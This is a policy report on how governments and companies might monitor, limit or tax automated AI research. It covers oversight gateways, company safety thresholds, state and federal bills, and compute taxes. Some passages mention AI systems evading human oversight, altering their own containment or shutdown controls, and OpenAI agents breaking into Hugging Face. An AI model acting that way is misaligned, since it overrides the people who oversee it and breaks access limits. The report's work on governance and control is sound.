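In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose that human researchers sort the actions they expect from the AI into tiers of risk before a project starts. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. For actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the training process for the next model or the tests that will judge it, people would have to read a written case and approve the action. Creating a successor would always need human approval.

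To enforce this, every action the AI takes passes through a gateway, which is ordinary software that records each one and can stop the AI at once. An AI model from a different company checks all the non-routine actions and a sample of the routine ones, and reports to a panel outside the developer. The gateway also stores a copy of its records outside the developer's company, so the developer cannot secretly change them.

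This gives an inspector two clear things to check: which actions AI may take alone, and whether it took any others. A company could still cheat by classifying risky actions as routine, or by having tired staff approve hundreds of changes a day. Comprehension audits would help with the second problem, because a person who had approved a change without understanding it would struggle to explain it.

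Requiring human approval does not guarantee a slow pace, however. A company that produced a new model every month would need only twelve signatures a year. The rule would slow the loop only if people took time to examine each model before approving it.

### The companies' own thresholds

The three leading American developers already have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. This report describes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

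| Policy | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Extensive logging, security research, alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | No deployment until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks |
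| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman researcher, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development, which must stop until the company has defined them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
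| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same measures, with still stronger security |

Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold calls for a halt. None of the measures listed for Anthropic requires it to slow its research. Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including protection against theft by hostile states and misuse by its own chief executive, but it does not promise to meet them alone.

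Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so together they grow 9-fold. At double the pace, they would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still only tripled, software would have to advance three times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation earlier.

A threshold of this kind may come too late. In the earlier 17-month example, software progress becomes three times as fast after about 12 and a half months and ten times as fast after about 17. A company that needed three months of new results to confirm that it had crossed Anthropic's threshold would have about six weeks left before progress became ten times as fast. OpenAI's speed test would be met even later, because progress would be more than ten times as fast before it had stayed at least five times as fast for three months.

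Anthropic partly avoids this problem by also counting progress that it expects but has not yet observed. In a securities filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document published a day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because one judgement is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Counting expected progress makes a warning earlier but harder to check, since a less candid company could forecast that it would stay below the threshold.

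A company can also change its own threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute, which a company under competitive pressure might be tempted to cut. Policies need revision as AI changes, but a threshold that the company can revise is a weak basis for a public rule.

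OpenAI has since suggested two other places for a line. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This would put a check within the training process, before a new model can start work on the next one. In November, *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

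OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a limit partly by its perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but post-training or a better harness can make a model much more useful for research without improving its perplexity. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be.

### What existing law reaches

Laws on consumer products usually apply when a company sells something, but the feedback loop runs mainly on models that a company uses itself, often without the restrictions it places on customers. Staff may use versions that never refuse a request and that can access private code and start training runs. Users, researchers and journalists can discover problems in a publicly released model, but outsiders have almost nothing to examine when a model is used only internally.

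*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main laws covered developers' internal use of AI models as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The European Union's AI Act probably covers some internal use too, and a code of practice explains how developers that sign it can comply with the Act.

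| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers internal use? | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use | Yes, with the same condition, for models with a link to New York | Probably, but untested |
| Regular information for the regulator | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General description of safety procedures, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
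| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Duty to report, including for unreleased models |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | No equivalent register of internal systems |

These duties are useful, but none of them limits automated research. A company could automate all of its research and still comply with the two state laws, as long as it assessed the risks, followed its own published safety framework and filed its reports.

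Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in the laws. The first is that their scope is unclear, because neither state defines "extensive" use. A company can therefore argue that a system is still an experiment long after its researchers have come to depend on it.

Second, internal systems can change faster than companies have to report on them. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day and keeps giving it new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, for instance because it has more tools or more inference compute, but the company judges which changes are material.

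Third, regulators depend on what companies tell them. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently verify them. California protects some safety staff who report problems, while the New York law has no such protection. By comparison, American nuclear regulators have inspectors at power plants who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

In Europe, the uncertainty is about whether the AI Act's definitions cover internal deployment. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption does not cover AI used to speed up the development of commercial models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the whole question as open, with arguments on both sides.

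Companies have started to adapt to these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

Legislators could fill some of the gaps without creating a new system. California and New York could define "extensive" use by what AI has permission to do. They could also ask companies to list those permissions and break down their research compute in each quarterly report. The states would still need inspectors who could check the reports against company records.

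### One company, three uses of AI

A hypothetical developer uses its best model only internally. The model writes test code for the company's research software, chooses which experiments to run, and approves changes to the training process for its successor. The company's AI is improving 1.5 times as fast as before. The table shows the result each of the main tests would probably give for each use.

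| Test | Writes test code | Chooses experiments | Approves training changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of the work | Rises a lot | Rises a little | Barely changes |
| Compute spent on AI labour | Rises | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| Survey of high-stakes decisions | Little effect | Warns | Warns |
| Risk tiers | Routine, unless the code helps to judge the next model | Routine if the experiments are easy to undo | Needs human approval |
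| Comprehension audit | Pass if someone can explain the code | Fail if nobody can explain the choices | Fail unless someone has studied the changes |

The company has not reached Anthropic's threshold, because its progress is not twice as fast and people still do essential work. It would have reached that threshold if it expected the pace of its progress to double soon. It may have reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, but not "Critical". Whether it has reached Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold depends on whether 1.5 times as fast counts as "substantially" faster.

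In California and New York, the company would have to include the risks from these uses in its quarterly summaries. It would probably also have to review its risk assessments before using the model so heavily, although it could argue that the use was not "extensive". Neither state could order it to put a person back in charge of training changes merely because AI now approved them. In Europe, its duties would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the Act.

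The approvals give AI the most direct influence over its successor, yet they hardly affect measures that count work or compute. If a regulator told this company to reduce AI's share of its research, the company could comply by having people write the test code again and leaving the approvals to AI.

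## What would bans, pauses and speed limits do?

A limit on automated AI research permanently weakens the feedback loop only if it stops the supply of AI research labour from growing as the software improves. A single cut or a short pause delays progress, which then accelerates again. These conclusions are inferred from the growth model described earlier, and nobody has tested them on a real developer.

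In 2026, American lawmakers proposed bans, pauses, caps on computing power and waiting periods, none of which is law yet. California's SB 27 fits the model best, because the state could tighten its limits as AI improved. Sponsors of the federal bills, which sound stronger, have had trouble defining what they want to ban.

### Cutting research labour or capping it

In the 17-month example from earlier, AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If a government ordered the company to run only half as many AI researchers as it otherwise would, research would slow by a factor of 2^1.40. Every doubling would take about 2.6 times as long, and nine doublings would take 45 months instead of 17. Research would still accelerate, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the one before, because better software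 would still let the company run more researchers on the same chips.

Under a fixed ceiling on research labour, by contrast, better software no longer brings more researchers. The remaining problems still get harder, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the last. The table shows how many months after the start each doubling would arrive.

| Doubling | No limit | Labour halved | Labour held constant |
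| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 7.9 | 21 | 14 |
| 3rd | 10.5 | 28 | 32 |
| 5th | 14.0 | 37 | 143 |
| 9th | 17.2 | 45 | about 2,400 |

For about two years, the halving slows progress more than the ceiling does. After that, the ceiling slows it far more, and under it the ninth doubling would take 200 years. That figure shows how much the pace of progress depends on whether labour can keep growing, but it is not a forecast, because a great deal would change in that time.

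The benefit of a cut also depends on λ, which describes how much extra researchers help. If λ were 0.6, halving the labour would stretch three years of progress to only about four and a half. The effect would be smaller still if a company switched off its least useful AI researchers first, as it probably would. Later cuts also cause less delay. In the example, a cut at the start delays the ninth doubling by 28 months, while a cut in month 14, after five doublings, delays it by only about five months.

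A ceiling on research labour is harder to enforce than a cut. Research labour depends on the number and quality of researchers, so a limit of 10,000 AI researchers would not hold it constant if they improved every month. A regulator could instead cap the share of a company's chips that runs AI researchers, but would then have to keep lowering the cap. Suppose the cap starts at 10%, and the company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does. If research labour stays constant, software becomes about 3.7 times as good in the first year. Each percentage point of the company's chips then supports about 12 times as much research labour, so the cap has to fall to about 0.8%.

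| Aim | Cap at the start | Cap after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the loop once | 10% | 10% |
| Keep software improving at a steady pace | 10% | 1.8% |
| Hold research labour constant | 10% | 0.8% |

Most companies would resist a cap that fell this fast, but leaving it at 10% would only produce a one-off cut.

### Limits on chips, pauses and waiting periods

A ceiling on chips alone is less reliable, because better software makes each chip do more. In the 17-month example, progress accelerates even though the company never gets another chip. A chip ceiling would stop the acceleration only if experiments needed so much computing power that extra researchers were of little use, and the evidence on that is still contradictory.

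In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a limit of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The halt would slow AI progress today, because much of that progress comes from more compute. But existing data centres could still run more and better AI researchers each year.

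Pauses have the opposite weakness if companies keep buying chips while research stops. If the company in the example increased its stock of chips 3.3-fold a year from the start, it would finish its ninth doubling after about 9 months. If it stopped all software research for the first 12 months but kept adding chips, it would finish after about 15 months. It would restart with more than three times as many AI researchers, so a year-long pause would delay it by only about six months. A pause would therefore work better combined with a limit on chips, at least if labour rather than experiments constrains research.

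A waiting period before a new model may do AI research becomes more restrictive as the loop speeds up. In the example, a 60-day wait is less than half as long as the first doubling, which takes four and a half months, but about four times as long as the ninth, which takes about two weeks. The company could keep using its previous model during the wait, but it could not put a new generation to work every two weeks.

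Developers would try to get around a required wait between model generations by making larger improvements in each generation, or by improving the software around an existing model (its harness). The rule would have to say whether a new harness or a round of post-training counts as a new generation. If these counted, even small improvements would be delayed, but if they did not, the rule would miss much of the feedback loop.

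### The bills in Congress

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares its penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

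The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban on only these systems would not restrict the feedback loop until a company was about to build one. If the loop was accelerating, regulators might have only weeks to notice by then.

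The bill would intervene earlier in the loop by banning AI systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that these six traits "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

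Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower ban, the Human Control Over AI Act, which he summarized for the broadcaster CNBC in late September (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

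That agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models and regulate the chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches could face criminal charges, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety groups, including METR, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

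Neither proposal is likely to pass soon in its current form. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Casar has said that in the new Congress he wants a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

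### California's speed limits

On 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two parts. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The California Office of Emergency Services could then do three things:

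- limit the computing power that a company devotes to frontier AI research
- delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research
- make companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risks.

Accounts of the bill differ on when these limits would start. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that companies would face a cap and a waiting period, which the office would adjust every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that any limit would first require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. Immediate limits would slow companies before anyone had proved that progress was accelerating dangerously, but waiting for findings might mean the limits come too late.

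Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) reads SB 27 as a serious attempt to slow AI down that could limit the speed of capability gains and even capabilities themselves. In the growth model, the bill's strength is that the state could keep changing the limits. A fixed cap would slow the loop once, after which the loop would continue. If the state lowered the cap whenever software improved or companies bought more chips, it could hold research labour roughly constant. A limit on all research compute would also cover experiments, so it would slow progress whether labour or experiments were the bottleneck.

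State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a simpler bill on the same day. It would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). This is probably SB 11, which Mowshowitz calls an outright moratorium. A second bill by McNerney would require outside human evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that the day's package of bills would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

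A fourth bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would require developers to assess and address severe risks, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. The bill would not set a pace for development, but the emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What would change or end the limit | Likely effect in the growth model |
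| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress | The ban is permanent, but the pause ends when a regulator has set rules | Stops the loop if the government enforces it as written |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned as of late September | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval | Depends on how the law defines self-improvement |
| SB 27 (Becker) | Introduced in California | The emergency office adjusts the limits | A one-off cut, or close to a ceiling if the state keeps tightening |
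| Temporary pause (McNerney) | Introduced in California | The pause expires or the state lifts it | A delay, shorter than the pause if companies keep adding chips |
| AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan) | Introduced in California | The emergency office lifts its order | Little, until the state orders a suspension |

Congress could also block all the California bills. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

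### Limits that lift when safeguards are ready

A conditional limit ends when a company has shown that certain safeguards work. Ordinary pauses do little good if nobody uses the time, but a conditional limit gives companies a commercial reason to do safety research, because that is how they get permission to continue. Khanna's ban would be conditional, and Microsoft has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, according to Newsweek.

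Choosing the conditions is the difficult part. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) offer a possible starting point in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They held a two-day workshop with 20 experts and agreed on two thresholds, each with two safeguards that developers should have in place by the time they reach it.

| Threshold | Definition | Safeguards due by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
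| AI automates most research and engineering | Giving up AI agents would cost the developer more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its AI, and tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
| AI can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | It could do so within about a year, with a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the compute of current frontier training | The developer quickly tells its government about new catastrophic risks, and security is good enough to prevent theft of the software, by people or by AI |

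Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", but a legislature could turn them into limits by requiring any developer that reached one to stop automating further until outside reviewers had confirmed the safeguards.

We may already have passed the first threshold. If AI makes staff more than twice as productive, giving it up would cut their output by more than half, roughly as much as laying off half of them. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in March 2026. That estimate is probably too high, but the company would have passed the threshold even if the true gain were only slightly more than twofold. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey would not be enough.

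Clymer and colleagues also warn that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A strict conditional limit introduced today could therefore become a long pause for a developer that started late. That developer would then press the regulator to accept weaker evidence.

This is a good reason to choose conditions that an inspector can test. An inspector can try to steal a model's weights, or start an unauthorised training run and see whether the company notices. It is important, but much harder, to test whether a model truly shares its developer's goals. If a company had to prove this before a limit was lifted, the limit might never be lifted.

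### Powers prepared for later

A government that is unsure whether the loop will accelerate could build up the information, legal authority and expert staff needed to act quickly, and decide later whether to impose the strictest limits. This approach is sometimes called "radical optionality". If the loop fades, the country will have paid for some inspectors and reports but will not have lost years of medical or economic progress.

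The mildest federal proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is a step in this direction. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, track how far AI is improving itself. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the act as a direct response to the July open letter from AI company employees. The act would not slow anything by itself, but a later limit would need this kind of information.

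Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene rapidly. AB 1 would give California such powers, and so would SB 27 if its limits turn out to depend on the emergency office's findings. In that case, according to Focal News, the office could intervene once it found that AI was accelerating fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

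Prepared powers only help if the government can use them in time. As with the companies' own thresholds, confirming that progress has sped up could take months, and progress could speed up further in that time. The government would then have to consider gentler options and issue an order, and a lawsuit by the company could take even longer.

Lawmakers could save time by deciding in advance what happens when a warning sign appears. For example, the law could automatically halve a company's cap on research compute when evaluators confirm that its rate of progress has doubled, and let the company argue for a higher cap afterwards. An automatic rule would sometimes act on a false alarm, such as a one-off jump from a new training method. That mistake would delay the company by a few months, but the government could reverse it, whereas it could not take back a capability that had already spread.

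### Can lawmakers define what they want to limit?

Schlangen's main objection to the Sanders bill is that it would criminalise today's AI for what future AI might do. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Its ban on systems that can "automate" AI research sets no minimum level of automation, and its sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Criminal penalties would apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so on purpose.

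The objection is sound, because the ban on possession could reach a university that runs a downloaded model to tune its own small networks. It could also stop AI from helping with alignment research, since a model that can do that work can usually help improve AI too. Sanders and Casar want to stop current frontier development for a while, so some of this breadth is intentional, but they could do that more precisely with a pause on training the largest models.

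Khanna's wording could also cover too little. If a court read "recursively self-improve" as narrowly as Anthropic does, a developer could avoid the ban by keeping one person in the process, even if that person only pressed a button.

SB 27 partly avoids the problem because it counts computing power, which companies already have to manage carefully. It would still need rules for sorting that computing power into categories. Independent evaluators could catch crude relabelling. But many projects improve both safety and capabilities, and a developer could count such projects towards its safety minimum.

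In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, policy writer Dean Ball argues more generally that officials could not currently design effective safety standards for frontier AI and would probably make existing practice worse. Advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so a rule written today might soon be obsolete.

Ball would rather have private organisations check whether developers keep their own safety promises, much as accountants audit a company's finances. Insurers could make cover depend on passing such a check. He estimates that financial audits cost listed companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. He acknowledges that the checkers could become too close to the industry, that high costs could shut out new companies, and that the checks could turn into box-ticking. He also discloses that he advises an AI insurance start-up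 and owns a small share of it.

His doubt is most convincing for detailed technical rules, such as how to secure an AI agent. A compute cap or a waiting period requires less knowledge of good safety practice, although somebody still has to choose the limit or the length of the wait. Private verification would not slow the loop, because a company can keep all its promises while its research accelerates. Verification could help enforce a speed limit, for example by checking SB 27's monthly reports, but it cannot replace one.

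Ball wrote his essay a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Mowshowitz, who shared some of Ball's worry about clumsy regulation, writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively, but that the risk is now worth taking. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, said companies skip even basic safety practices because they are afraid of falling behind.

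### Who would gain from a limit?

The form of a limit affects which companies benefit. Limiting every company to the same percentage of its chips is easier to defend as equal treatment, but it preserves the leader's advantage. Suppose one developer has a million chips and another has 200,000. If each may use 10% of its chips for AI research, the larger company can still use five times as many as the smaller one. If each may use 20,000 chips, they have equal amounts for research, and the limit restrains the larger company much more.

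The effect of a limit also depends on which companies it covers. Khanna's agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but a law that named those companies could miss a fast-growing rival. Becker said his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers. A sixth company would come under the limit if it overtook one of those five, but officials would first have to measure which developers were fastest.

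Officials with wide discretion could also favour some companies for political reasons. US officials exercised some of this discretion in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that a licensing system existed in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

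The episode shows that a government with the legal power can restrict a frontier model quickly. It also supports the critics, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two competitors equally if the criteria are secret. A law such as SB 27 could reduce this danger by requiring the state to publish its reasons for each limit, apply the same test to every developer, and offer a quick appeal.

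Restricting a model's release is the wrong way to slow the feedback loop, because the loop depends mainly on companies using their models internally. A company that cannot sell its best model no longer needs chips to serve it to customers. Unless the restriction also covers internal use, the company could use those chips to develop the next model.

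## Could taxes, liability or shifted resources discourage the loop?

A government could make automated AI research less profitable and let each company decide how much to do. The most promising way to slow the loop through such incentives is a tax on the compute used for the research, but the rate would have to rise as AI improves. None of the main American tax proposals of 2026 targets automated AI research, and a tax on AI sales could make it slightly more attractive. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent moderate accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent accidents whose damage exceeds what they can pay. Subsidies and prizes can strengthen safety research and defences, but they slow the loop only if they draw chips away from AI research.

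### How a corrective tax works

A corrective tax makes a company pay for harm it would otherwise leave to others. In theory, the rate should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. In the earlier example of two racing companies, going fast gains a company 1 point but takes 3 from its rival and 10 from outsiders, so the ideal tax is 13. But any tax above 1 would be enough to make both companies go slowly. A government that underestimated the harm tenfold and charged 1.3 would still get that result.

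In practice, nobody knows how much companies gain from speed or how much harm they risk. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might address, but call its probability and cost inherently speculative. For a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and $1 trillion if it is 1 in 100. A government could avoid needing these estimates by choosing an acceptable pace of progress and raising the tax until companies kept to it.

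Taxes have practical advantages over new kinds of regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect and audit them, and that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while other bills often need a supermajority. The revenue could also pay for AI inspectors. But Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, warn that slowing AI and raising money conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little revenue. An agency that depended on this revenue would lose its budget if the tax sharply reduced AI use.

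### Why the rate would have to rise

Suppose a company has a fixed budget for running AI researchers. A 100% tax on compute would double its price, so the company could run half as many. The tax would slow the loop once, like the one-off cut discussed earlier, and the loop would then accelerate as before.

To stop the acceleration, the tax has to rise as software improves. The table shows the required rates, starting from zero and using the values from the 17-month example.

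| Times software has doubled | Tax that keeps progress at a steady pace | Tax that holds research labour constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 21% | 100% |
| 2 | 47% | 300% |
| 3 | 78% | 700% |
| 5 | 163% | 3,100% |

The rates in the middle column are high but conceivable. Software would keep doubling every four and a half months, and after almost two years the company would pay 2.6 times the untaxed price to run its AI researchers. The rates in the last column soon amount to a ban on expansion.

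AI companies' budgets are also growing. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, and a research budget that grew as fast would double in less than eight months, which would cancel out a constant 100% tax. A rising tax would have to offset this growth too.

Governments would also struggle to predict how companies would respond to a given tax rate. Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of how easily labour can replace compute. If the price of research compute doubled, companies would use 83% less of it per employee according to the first estimate, and about the same amount according to the second. A tax therefore gives a government less control over the pace than a cap does, but it lets companies continue the research they value most.

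A legislature could tie the tax rate to how capable AI is or to how fast it is improving. A rate tied to capability would rise even if progress were steady. If the rate depended on speed and started at zero for today's pace, companies would pay nothing unless progress accelerated, so the tax would cost very little if fears of a runaway loop proved wrong. But speed is measured with a delay, so the tax would take effect late.

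Lawmakers have already proposed similar adjustments for other purposes. One bill would tax AI at a rate that rises with unemployment. Another, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines large AI models by a training compute threshold, which the Treasury would adjust every year as training becomes more efficient. A yearly adjustment would be too slow for an accelerating loop, since software doubles five times in the first 14 months of the example.

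A tax on compute also rewards companies for using less of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes this as an advantage and suggests taxing the number of calculations a company performs to discourage waste. But efficiency gains drive the feedback loop. A constant tax would give companies an extra reason to set their AI researchers to work on efficiency, and each success would let them run more of them on each chip. Raising the rate as software improves would counteract this for the industry overall, but each company would still benefit from being more efficient than its rivals.

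### Research or product work?

A tax on research compute requires someone to decide what counts as research. An AI agent might repair code that both researchers and customers use, or a company might train a better programming assistant that it both sells and uses to build its next model. If research were taxed at 100% and product work were untaxed, companies would classify as much of their work as possible as product work. They might also buy AI labour from another company or move the research abroad.

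Tax officials would have little data to check these claims against. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns about AI companies is how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour. Monthly compute reports like those California is considering would help.

Companies can also game fixed thresholds. According to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, a bill from Senator Mark Warner would deny a tax break to data centres that use "at least 20 percent" of their capacity for AI. An owner could spread AI work across several sites and keep each at 19%.

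It would be safer to tax all the compute a company uses internally and refund the tax for uses it can prove are exempt, such as safety research. Officials would then not have to find every hidden research project, though they would still need to watch for sham sales to affiliated companies.

The American tax credit for research, which can cover rented cloud computing, offers another check on companies that might label research as product work to avoid the tax. A company that claimed the credit for a project would struggle to call the same project product work. But if the tax were much larger than the credit, companies would give up the credit. Lawmakers could at least stop subsidising automated AI research before taxing it.

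### The taxes lawmakers have proposed

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveys American bills and drafts up to August 2026. These proposals are meant to help displaced workers, compensate communities near data centres or share AI's profits.

The most relevant proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in Congress by Representative Greg Casar. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%. The money would pay for new jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

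Summaries of the bill differ on whether it would apply to internal research. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes a tax on tokens that companies sell. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, describes a tax on tokens processed, with exclusions for some research. Even if the 2% rate applied to all automated research, it would delay the ninth doubling in the 17-month example by only about two weeks.

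If the tax covered only sales, it would make using chips to serve customers slightly less profitable relative to research. Companies would then have a small reason to shift chips into research, although they would also have less money to buy new ones. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI use, which would have the same weakness.

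Other proposals would tax data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge large ones 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the tax would add less than 1% to the rental cost. The tax would apply equally to AI research, medical research and video streaming.

Sanders's bill would instead make large AI companies issue enough new shares to give the public half of each company. A public commission would appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. The commission would hold half the votes at every frontier developer, but the bill forbids it to use them to coordinate competitors. That rule protects customers from a cartel, and it probably also prevents the commission from slowing all the developers together to end the race.

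Many economists and business groups oppose any tax on compute. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that such a tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls it about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, though he allows that it might make sense for someone who wants less AI. These objections are strong against a tax on all AI computing but weaker against a tax on automated AI research that exempts hospitals, factories and other users.

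### Liability for accidents

Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm. In most cases, American courts require victims to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. In an article on AI models in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan considers both, including the strict liability that courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms.

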